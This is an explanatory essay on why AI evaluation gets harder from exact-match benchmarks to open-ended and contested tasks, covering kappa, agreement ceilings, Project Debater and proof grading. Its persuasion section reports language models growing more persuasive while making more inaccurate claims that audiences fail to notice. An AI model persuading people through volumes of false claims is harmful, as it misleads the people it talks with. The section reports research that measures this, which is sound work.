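# Why AI systems become harder to evaluate as tasks move from single measurable answers to open-ended reasoning and contested social and scientific questions

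## What makes a task easy or hard to score

An evaluation is a procedure for finding out how well an AI system does something. It has four parts: a task, the system's output, a rule that turns the output into a score, and a claim based on the score. A chess program is easy to evaluate because the rule is to count wins and the claim is only that the program wins more often than its opponents. Most of the evaluations discussed here concern language models, which are programs that answer written requests with text. Many of these evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers can use to test many models.

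*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, as a worked example. A model gives a short answer to each problem, and the scoring rule checks whether it exactly matches a *reference answer*, an answer fixed in advance as correct. People take a high score as evidence of mathematical reasoning, which is a wider claim than that the answers match. Reasoning is here the *construct*, the quality that the test's makers want to measure. *Validity* is the degree to which a score supports the claim made from it, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they ask for more clarity when people extend the result to logical reasoning.

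*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated scoring, or scoring by different people, gives the same result. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) found a case of reliability without much validity. IFEval is a benchmark of formatting instructions about things like length and keywords. A program checks compliance by rule, so the same output always gets the same score. Zhou and Shbita tested a dummy system that prints "AAA" whatever the instruction, and it scored 17.55, compared with 19.72 for GPT-2, an early language model. The scoring was repeatable, but it gave credit for output that nobody would call following instructions. This result applies to the bottom of the scale, since a model near the top must do much more than print one token.

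### Three difficulties and a city's water supply

When people call a task hard to evaluate, they may mean that a correct answer exists but checking it takes a lot of work, that many different answers are acceptable, or that people disagree about what counts as good. Real tasks often combine these problems, which is probably why they are easy to confuse, but the remedies differ. The example of fluoridation, adding fluoride to public drinking water to prevent tooth decay, helps to distinguish them.

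To score an answer about the concentration of fluoride in a city's water, a grader has to check the plant's records or test a sample. Official recommendations and policies don't establish the actual level. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommend 0.7 milligrams per litre, according to Charniak (2026), in *Two Rivers City Council votes 7-2 to end fluoride*, but a city's water may contain a different amount. Albany, New York, moved to add fluoride in 2024, yet Ashley (2026), in *Albany unable to add fluoride to water*, reported that the city was struggling to obtain the acid it needs. A model that inferred Albany's fluoride level from the city's policy would get it wrong, and a grader who relied on the same policy would mark the answer correct. Checking the actual level takes time and money, but two competent people using the same instrument should get nearly the same number.

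Cost can be a serious obstacle even where programs do most of the scoring. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that running HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, once on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. A larger budget solves this problem but does less for the other two.

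Suppose someone argues that fluoridated water reduces tooth decay, that Cheney, a city in Washington State, fluoridates its water, and that Cheney should therefore continue. The conclusion does not follow, because neither premise says that a city should do whatever reduces tooth decay. Supporters and opponents of fluoride can both see this, and a yes-or-no answer is easy to check against a reference. Scoring becomes harder when the task asks for an explanation, because there are several good ones. Someone might name the missing premise, or offer a parallel case, such as a ban on all sugar, which would also reduce tooth decay but which few people would think a city should therefore impose. Someone else might repair the argument and point to the repair.

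Requiring an exact match with one of these explanations would mark the others wrong. The same problem can arise with much simpler answers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that "Madison" and "The capital is Madison" are different strings, though either may answer the same question. Evaluators can instead mark answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria, often with points, as physicians have written for medical advice. They can also use a *pairwise comparison*, which means judging which of two answers is better without scoring either one. A *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, can apply the rubric or make the comparison.

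The winner of a pairwise comparison may still be a bad answer. A model judge can favour long answers or be affected by the order in which it receives them, and Raschka recommends first checking it against a smaller set of human scores. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes criteria from metrics, which are easy to confuse in practice. A criterion is the aspect of an output that makes it good, such as logical coherence, while a metric is the mathematical function that assigns it a number. An evaluator who confuses the two cannot check whether the metric suits the criterion.

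The council has to decide whether the city should fluoridate its water. Cheney's leaders are considering ending the programme as they face infrastructure costs and other priorities. Local dentists are concerned, and KXLY's *Cheney weighs ending water fluoridation as city faces infrastructure costs, PFAS priorities* (2026) puts the reduction in tooth decay from fluoridation at about 25%. In Two Rivers, Wisconsin, the council voted 7–2 to stop, and Charniak reports that the members who voted to stop said the city should not force fluoride on residents. A council member could accept the 25% figure and still vote that way. No laboratory result would show the vote to be a mistake, because the disagreement is about how much weight to give choice, health and money.

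This is a *socio-scientific issue*, a question that draws on science but that nobody can settle without weighing social, economic or moral considerations. A grader can still check parts of an answer, such as the concentrations it cites and the inferences it draws. An answer that treated the existence of any dental benefit as an open question would commit *false balance*, which means presenting a question as open when the evidence has largely settled it. Possible harm from high exposure is a different case, because the US Environmental Protection Agency has released a protocol for a new toxicity assessment, according to Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*. A grader therefore has to decide how settled the evidence is for each part of an answer, and graders may differ on that too.

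Better instruments would help measure the concentration, and a more flexible rubric would help score the explanations, but neither would bring the two sides in Two Rivers to agree. An evaluator can collect votes on which answer about fluoridation is best and call the majority view correct, but the score then measures how closely an answer matches those voters' views. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a growing line of research that rejects the assumption that every item has one objective label. Evaluators also rely on this assumption when they choose a model judge. They usually pool several human ratings of each item into one "gold" label and pick the judge that matches these labels most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) reports that, in experiments, existing methods of this kind could select judges that performed up to 34% worse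 than those selected by alternative methods.

### How far two judges agree

Once people or models do the marking, an evaluator needs to know whether another judge would have given the same marks. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often or how closely separate judges give the same verdict on the same output. The simplest measure is the share of outputs on which they agree. It flatters them, because two people who marked at random would also agree now and then. Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the formula as

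κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share to expect by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse.

Suppose two raters mark 100 answers as good or bad. They agree on 80, and each of them calls 70 good. Those totals leave only one way to fill in the table:

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad | Total |
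|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: good | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Rater A: bad | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each ignored the answers and tossed a weighted coin that comes up "good" 70% of the time. Both coins would come up "good" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and "bad" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. Here the raters disagree on 20% of the answers, compared with 42% expected by chance, which is a reduction of slightly more than half.

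Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If two raters still agree on 80 out of 100 answers but each calls 90 answers good, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa drops to about −0.11. Kappa is this low because the raters never agreed on which answers were bad. Another version, the Brennan–Prediger kappa, calculates chance agreement as if every rater flipped a fair coin, and it gives 0.60 in both cases. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the name of its formula and each rater's totals. No version explains why the raters disagree. Careless raters and raters with opposed principles can produce the same table, and raters who share a blind spot can reach a kappa of 1.

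### The ceiling that noisy marks impose

Disagreement among raters limits how well any system can score against their marks. Suppose 60% of qualified people would call a certain kind of answer good and 40% would call it bad, and the evaluator treats the verdict of one of them, picked at random, as correct. Even a perfect system can do no better than say "good" every time, which will match the marks 60% of the time. The highest expected score for a perfect system against noisy human marks, here 60%, is the *agreement ceiling*.

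Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, calculate how disagreement among experts affects a competent expert's score. If each expert sides with the majority of colleagues 60% of the time, another expert's expected accuracy is 60%, and the probability of scoring at least 80 on 100 items is about 0.000016. If experts side with the majority 90% of the time, that probability is 0.99. Results from a set of chest X-rays were consistent with the theory. Elangovan and colleagues compared three radiologists' answers with the majority label from five others. The three averaged 95% accuracy when the five had been unanimous and 63% when the five had split three to two.

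Noise of this kind also hides differences between strong and weak performers. For example, when labels for the presence of medical support devices were unanimous, the radiologists scored more than 22 points higher than two recent models on F1, a measure that combines missed findings and false alarms. On the split cases, the models scored a few points higher than the radiologists, because the radiologists' scores fell while the models' scores stayed roughly the same. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low agreement, since a single average can make a weak system look as good as an expert.

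A system can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other without any special insight, so human agreement is not a ceiling on its score, though it is sometimes treated as one. In the 60–40 example, two raters drawn at random would agree on only 52% of answers (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a system that always gives the more popular verdict would match a single rater on 60%. The highest achievable score also depends on the reference the evaluator chooses. If the evaluator uses the majority verdict of five raters instead of a single rater's, the same system matches about 68% of the time.

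The estimated human ceiling also depends on the statistical method. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled for emotion by an average of between three and four people each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, different methods put the unavoidable error rate anywhere from 26% to 39%. The only claim that held up under all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of a representative classifier's errors were unavoidable. The upper bounds in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), which are based on how well single raters correlate with the pooled marks, are also estimates that a model can exceed, so a score above the supposed human ceiling is weak evidence of superhuman judgement.

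### What benchmark makers do about validity

Bean and colleagues reviewed published benchmarks to see how far their builders take this into account. They began with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them down by keyword, screened the remainder with a language model, and read what was left by hand. This gave them 445 benchmarks, which 29 experts coded with a questionnaire on each benchmark's construct, task, scoring and claims.

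Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the construct they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the construct has many possible definitions or no clear one. Evidence that the benchmark was valid appeared in 53.4% of the papers. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most of the papers don't help readers tell a real difference between two models from luck. The field has mostly tested tasks that come with reference answers. Exact matching was by far the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3% of the papers, compared with 17.1% for model judges and 13.0% for human ratings.

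Bean and colleagues had second reviewers code a random sample of 46 papers. The mean kappa across the categorical questions was 0.524, which indicates moderate agreement, though they used the Brennan–Prediger version of kappa, unlike the worked example above. Disagreement between reviewers probably matters more for judgements such as whether a definition is "contested" than for whether a paper reports a statistical test. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which are influential.

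### Evaluation as social-science measurement

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that social scientists already know these problems. For more than fifty years they have measured things like ideology, democracy and media bias, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Reasoning, stereotyping and harm share both difficulties, and Wallach and colleagues conclude that evaluating generative AI is the same sort of measurement task.

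The borrowed method has four levels. The top level is the background concept, the whole loose collection of meanings that people attach to a word. The evaluator narrows it to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that specifies which observable things count. The evaluator then uses the definition to build instruments, such as instructions for raters and rules for adding up their marks, and the instruments produce the measurements. The main example is text that demeans social groups. A definition might list particular patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and raters would then count them. A disabled reader might object that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", and more careful counting would not answer this objection because it concerns the definition.

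Separating disputes about what a concept means from disputes about how to measure it lets people with no technical training argue about the definition. It also shows when an argument over scores is really about meaning. Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a loose concept to a way of measuring it, without first defining it precisely. For example, results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and on FrontierMath are both called mathematical reasoning. But the MATH paper describes its target as problem-solving ability, while the FrontierMath paper refers to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research.

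One objection to the framework is that researchers already check their instruments against labelled data. The framework's proponents answer that this covers only one narrow sense of validity, and that the labels may themselves need validating. Another objection is that current evaluations "kind of work", to which they respond that this is no longer enough when so many people use the systems. They partly concede a more serious limit, which is that there is no definitive answer to how valid an evaluation must be. Two groups with different values can also each write a clear definition of a good answer on fluoridation, measure it well, and rank the same models in opposite orders. The framework would usefully show exactly where their definitions differ, but it gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

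Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts from the philosophy of psychology of how a construct such as reasoning should be defined. The causal account requires that the construct exist and cause the score, which is hard to defend for a language model. On the inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence supports a given interpretation and use of the score, which leaves the construct itself thinly defined. Freiesleben prefers an older view, on which a construct gets its meaning from its expected relations to other constructs. A good measure of reasoning, for instance, should correlate in predictable ways with measures of memory. The best-developed map of such relations describes human abilities, and Freiesleben accepts that the map for language models may differ.

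Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used 56 benchmarks and 53 models to test whether benchmarks meant to measure the same construct rank models similarly. Two reasoning benchmarks generally did not rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did, as they should if reasoning and knowledge are distinct constructs. Safety benchmarks with the same label often gave weakly related rankings. In a comparison across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared construct did, and whether a benchmark used a model judge made the largest difference.

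Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. This may be because accuracy doesn't distinguish prejudice from poor reasoning. For example, one passage mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model may answer "John" because of either prejudice or poor reasoning. These correlations could also arise without any flaw in the tests. A single general ability might raise a model's scores on every capability test, and a word like "safety" may cover several properties that need not be correlated.

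### Ill-defined tasks

Zhou and Shbita call a task ill-defined when its goals, constraints or criteria are underspecified, ambiguous or inherently subjective, so that no fixed objective standard can determine success. Their first case is following complex instructions, where a request combines several demands that depend on each other. On ComplexBench, a benchmark of this type, the same model judge's scores for the same outputs varied by up to 2% when only the random seed changed. They also cite a finding that IFEval scores can drop by up to 61.8% when the prompts are reworded, which makes it doubtful that the benchmark measures a stable ability.

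Their broad definition covers both tasks with many acceptable answers and tasks where people disagree about what is good, but their remedy works better for the first kind. They recommend rules for whatever a program can check, model judges only for narrow and explicit criteria, and a separate score for each criterion. They tried this on a task in which a model turns a written description into a sequence diagram, which shows the messages passed between parts of a system. A program can check whether the diagram's code is well formed, and model judges can then assess the diagram's logic and completeness.

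A combined score can hide improvement on a single criterion. When Zhou and Shbita added worked examples to the prompt, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's logic score rose from 67.71 to 80.58, but its combined score, which weighted every criterion equally, fell. Whether the diagrams improved overall depends on whether equal weights are right. The person who has to use a diagram can usually judge that, but there is no such user to settle the weights when a city council weighs dental health against residents' freedom to choose.

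## A machine that debates people: IBM's Project Debater

IBM has often tested its research in public contests. Its chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997, and its Watson system beat the best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. *IBM's AI 'Miss Debater' Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* (Carville and Kahn, 2019) reports that Noam Slonim, an IBM researcher in Israel, had the idea for a debating machine that same year. His idea became Project Debater, which argued against expert human debaters in front of live audiences in 2018 and 2019.

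The rules of chess and *Jeopardy!* determine who wins, but debate has no single agreed metric for picking a winner. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this in *An autonomous debating system*, which describes the debating machine and how they tested it. They therefore had to decide what to count, and different ways of counting gave different winners.

### Games and debates

Slonim and colleagues call games the "comfort zone" of AI and name four features of games that debate lacks. The rules of a game define a winner, so a program can play, see the result and adjust, which is the basis of reinforcement learning. A debate often has no clear winner. The rules of a game also define each move, and a program can often calculate how good a move is, whereas a debater may say almost anything next. Slonim and colleagues think that even a perfect method of picking the winner wouldn't have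 made debate solvable by the game-playing techniques of the time, because a debate has too much state to record and too many possible moves.

A game-playing program can also win with tactics that people can't interpret, whereas a debater whose argument nobody can follow will probably lose, especially if the audience picks the winner. Many of the winning game programs learned from large amounts of structured data, such as records of complete games between people, but no collection of debates was large enough to train a debating system the same way. The shortage of debate data matters much less now, since the language models that later beat champion debaters in text conversations were general-purpose systems that the experimenters steered with a prompt.

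Project Debater used four modules to build its speeches. One searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence about the motion (the proposition under debate) and classified each as for or against. Another held general arguments that people had written or edited, such as the risk that a ban will create a black market. A rebuttal module predicted what the opponent might say, checked a transcript of the opponent's speech for those claims and chose responses. The last module removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by theme and fitted them into a template for a synthetic voice to read.

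### The vote of February 2019

The best-known test took place in San Francisco on 11 February 2019. Project Debater argued that the government should subsidize preschool, and Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world university championships, argued against. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave a four-minute opening speech, a four-minute rebuttal and a two-minute summary. The audience, which numbered about 800 according to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*, voted before and after, and the side that gained more votes would win. Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019) and The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019) give the same totals for both votes:

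| | For subsidies | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 79% | 13% | 8% |
| After | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| Change | −17 points | +17 points | 0 |

Natarajan won, because the 17% shift in opinion was from the machine's side to his. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI takes on world-class debater in argument about preschool* (2019) described the result as an apparent draw because it counted this shift twice, as 17% changing their minds in each direction.

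Before the debate, 79% of the audience agreed with Project Debater and 13% with Natarajan, so the machine could win over at most 21% and Natarajan up to 87%. Slonim and colleagues point out that such an unbalanced start puts a heavier burden on the leading side. As a rough illustration, suppose the speakers were equally persuasive, and each won over a quarter of the people who did not already agree with them. Project Debater would gain 5.25 points (a quarter of 21) and lose 19.75 (a quarter of 79), leaving 64.5% in favour of subsidies. Natarajan would gain 21.75 points, lose 3.25 and finish on 31.5%. The actual figures were 62% and 30%.

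So the vote came out much as it would have with two equally persuasive speakers. This doesn't show that they were equal, because the fraction of a quarter was chosen to fit the result. The calculation also predicts that the undecided share would halve, but it did not change. People who have already taken a side may also be harder to move than undecided people. Still, the totals alone don't show whether a speaker was better or just had more people left to persuade.

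There is still a good case for counting gains. Potash and Rumshisky (2017), who worked with transcripts of debates scored this way, call the method a natural way to allow for sides that are harder to argue and audiences that start out biased. If the final majority had decided the contest, Project Debater would have won by 62% to 30%, mostly because of the audience's views before the debate. Counting gains removes this advantage, but it favours the side that starts with fewer supporters.

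Slonim's team also asked the audience which speaker had better enriched their knowledge. Felix reports that 58% named Project Debater and 20% named Natarajan. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim said that the machine scored significantly higher than people on this question in almost all of its debates. Natarajan won that evening on votes gained, but Project Debater's side had the final majority, and the machine did better on the knowledge question.

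A single debate would be weak evidence under any of these rules. Carville and Kahn describe an audience of journalists, technology insiders and software engineers at an IBM conference. The motion was not in the system's training data, but *Advances in Debating Technologies* (Slonim, 2021) states that IBM selected it from the test set after assessing the chances of a meaningful debate, so it was not a random sample of the topics the machine might face. Natarajan could also use tone and pauses to hold the audience's attention, and Slonim told Carville and Kahn that delivery is "human territory".

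The 2018 debates had much smaller audiences. Open to Debate's *An IBM computer debates humans, and wins, in a new, nuanced competition* reports that Noa Ovadia, arguing against government subsidies for space exploration, moved a net two people out of a few dozen to her side. In a second debate, about telemedicine, the machine changed nine people's stances. When the margin is as small as Ovadia's, a couple of people pressing the wrong button or changing their minds for an unrelated reason could have altered the outcome.

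### Ratings instead of votes

Slonim and colleagues could not assemble a large, impartial audience each time they needed to measure progress during development. Instead, they asked crowd workers who had done well on earlier annotation tasks to read speeches as if they were in a debate audience. The tests used 78 motions.

One test covered only opening speeches, because Slonim and colleagues knew of no other automatic system that could take part in a full debate. Each motion had up to nine speeches. One came from Project Debater, one from a program that summarizes several documents, and one from a version of GPT-2 that the team had adapted to write speeches. Four more were strung together from separate arguments, which came from GPT-2, from a search tool, from human writers, or from Project Debater's own search after people had removed the unsuitable ones. Human experts delivered the other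 two.

Fifteen annotators read each speech without knowing where it came from. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that "This speech is a good opening speech for supporting the topic". Project Debater scored significantly higher than all other methods, including those that relied on human-written or human-checked arguments. It scored significantly lower than the human experts, but the gap was fairly small.

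The other test was closer to a debate. For each motion, 20 annotators read an opening speech by Project Debater, an opposing speech by a human expert, and a second speech by Project Debater that was meant to include a rebuttal. They rated their agreement with the statement "The first speaker is exemplifying a decent performance in this debate". Project Debater's average score was above the neutral score of 3 on all but three motions, and at least 4 on 50 of the 78 (64%).

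An average of 4 would mean little if annotators gave that score to anything resembling a speech, so Slonim and colleagues included two controls. In one, they replaced the machine's second speech with one it had produced for a different motion. In the other, both supporting speeches were opening speeches from the weaker automatic methods. Project Debater scored significantly higher than both controls, so the annotators were paying at least some attention to whether the speeches were good and belonged in the debate.

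The controls do not show how Project Debater compares with a person over a whole debate, because no experienced human debater took the same test. Slonim and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the annotators judged only two of the machine's speeches and read them as text, which is a compromise compared with watching a live debate. A "decent" rating is also a lower standard than winning. In addition, nobody in this test attacked what the machine had said, because the human expert had recorded the opposing speech in reply to a different human's opening.

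Because the team used the same 78 motions for years, it might have gradually tuned the system to them. Slonim and colleagues tested the system on 36 new motions and found that any such effect was small. On the new motions, the machine produced an average of 1,496 words per debate where in-house annotators gave high scores and 793 where they gave low scores. It produced less when its newspapers contained few relevant arguments or when its strict filters removed them. The low-scoring debates also contained the most serious errors. In a debate on whether to stop subsidizing athletes, for example, the machine offered several arguments about athletes' poor health and only partly addressed the subsidies. Longer speeches were probably better in several ways at once, so it is hard to know how much length itself raised the scores.

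The ratings from the opening-speech test later became a benchmark for model judges. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, asked 23 language models to score 631 of the speeches on the same five-point scale. Some models agreed with individual annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The stronger models often ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower marks. Qwen-72B, for instance, gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, as the annotators had, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than the annotators. A result like "at least 4 on 50 of 78 motions" therefore depends on how generous the judges are. A stricter panel could rank the motions in the same order but score far fewer of them at 4 or above.

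Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches on the same topics. The best model judge from each of five families rated them above the human experts' speeches. These included judges from other developers, so the result can't be explained only by models favouring their own style. No people rated the new speeches, though. The judges had agreed well with people about speeches from the GPT-2 era, which is some reason to expect people to like the new ones too, but the judges had never been checked on writing this fluent.

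### Persuasion and accuracy

A before-and-after vote measures a change of opinion, so it is a suitable test of whether a machine can persuade people. It is weaker evidence that the machine argued well, because an audience may also respond to a speaker's voice, confidence or amount of material. Experts can rate the arguments directly, and members of the public can vote on which of two chatbot answers they prefer, but neither method shows whether persuasive speakers tend to be accurate. Large experiments since 2025 have tested this by measuring persuasion and accuracy in the same conversations.

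*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) studied 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The persuasive effect was the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The San Francisco debate had no control group, so its vote could not show how opinions would have changed without either speaker.

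The researchers also examined 466,769 factual claims that the models made. A model with web access rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. On a subset of the claims, these ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies, and the best was simply to tell the model to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence instruction, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Some of the other comparisons were:

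| Comparison | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama models that sent whichever reply a second model predicted would persuade best | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models trained to imitate earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| A Llama model told to use made-up information, compared with the facts-and-evidence instruction | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

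Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that falsehood itself was not what persuaded people. The number of claims seems to have mattered more. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim went with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that more inaccurate claims went with more persuasion. A likely explanation is that models become more persuasive by producing more information, and that a larger share of it is wrong when they are pushed to produce a lot. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

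*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues by vote, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn cash bonuses. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control conversation, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Slonim and colleagues could still say in 2021 that humans prevailed in debate, but that is no longer true.

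The models' advantage depended heavily on how fast and how much they could write. In these text conversations, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. Project Debater and Natarajan had equal speaking time, which removed most of this advantage. The result of a contest between a current model and a champion could therefore depend on whether the organisers limit time, words or neither.

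The 2026 experiments also suggest that audiences are poor at noticing false claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If people had been good at discounting false claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate also had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so an evaluator can infer very little about a system's accuracy from the fact that it wins arguments.

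Project Debater's 58% to 20% win on the question about enriched knowledge is also poor evidence that the audience learned something true. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. Project Debater drew on published articles, so it may well have taught its audience something true, but somebody would have to check the claims in the transcript to find out.

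Starting opinions mattered in these experiments too. The models' advantage over people was 8.7 points among participants with fairly low initial agreement (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those with fairly high initial agreement (the 75th). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to increase their agreement, which is the problem Project Debater faced with an audience that was 79% on its side. Random assignment helps because it gives human and AI persuaders similar audiences, whereas each side in a staged debate starts with whatever supporters it happens to have.

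Most of the change in opinion did not last. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated their attitudes again. In the conversations the researchers could follow up, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The San Francisco audience voted as soon as the debate ended, when any effect of the speeches was probably near its largest.

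## Mathematics: from matching an answer to reading a proof

Mathematicians, like debaters, write long arguments that others must judge, but mathematicians largely agree on what makes an argument good. A proof must show that its conclusion follows from accepted assumptions, so one with a gap fails even if every reader finds it persuasive. Two good proofs of the same theorem may still look completely different. Mathematics is therefore a useful test of whether open-ended work is hard to score because good answers vary or because people disagree about the standard.

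### Right answers without proofs

The best-known tests of AI in mathematics ask for a number or formula that a program can compare with a reference answer, as GSM8K does. A problem from the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's strongest school students, illustrates the weakness of this method. Problem 5 asks for which positive integers k the expression

[C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k] / (n + 1)

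is a whole number for every positive integer n. Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. When n = 2, the three values of C are 1, 2 and 1, so the expression is (2 + 2^k)/3. For k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 this gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6, and it is easy to guess that the answer is "all even k". The guess is right, but the calculation only rules out the odd numbers. The hard part is to show that every even k works for every n, and a test that checks only the final answer would give full marks to someone who hadn't attempted it.

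Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, introduced IMO-Bench, which tests answers and proofs separately. It is named after the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest of its kind. One part has 400 problems with short answers. A model judge marks these, so equivalent answers in different notation can count as correct. The judge agreed with human markers on 791 of 800 answers. Another part has 60 problems that require full proofs, which human experts marked from 0 to 7. Some of the scores, as percentages, were:

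| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 |
| Grok 4 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 |
| o3 | 61.1 | 54.8 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8 | 29.0 | 3.8 |

The advanced proof problems are harder than many of the short-answer problems, which probably explains part of the drop from left to right. This greater difficulty can't explain the difference between o3 and DeepSeek R1, because both attempted the same problems. Their short-answer scores were almost equal, but o3 scored nearly twice as high on the basic proofs and more than five times as high on the advanced ones.

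A model may also have memorized an answer. Luong and colleagues took short-answer problems from past contests and changed the names and numbers, rephrased the text, or added irrelevant details. Every model they tested did worse on the rewritten problems than on the originals.

### Experts mark the proofs

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had experts mark full proofs by 11 models on the six USAMO problems. Each model tried each problem four times. The four markers had all been on their country's IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for it. Two of them independently marked each problem from 0 to 7, so a perfect paper would earn 42 points. The USAMO doesn't publish marking schemes, so the researchers wrote their own, using community forum solutions that the markers had checked. Markers could award points for sound approaches that the scheme didn't cover.

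The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 8 and 10.3, and the other seven models scored 2 or less. Most of the top four's points came from the two easiest problems. On Problem 5, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. The markers saw the top four models' proofs after the first round of marking, when the work was no longer fully anonymous. This may have affected the marks, but probably not enough to explain the gap between 8 points and 2.

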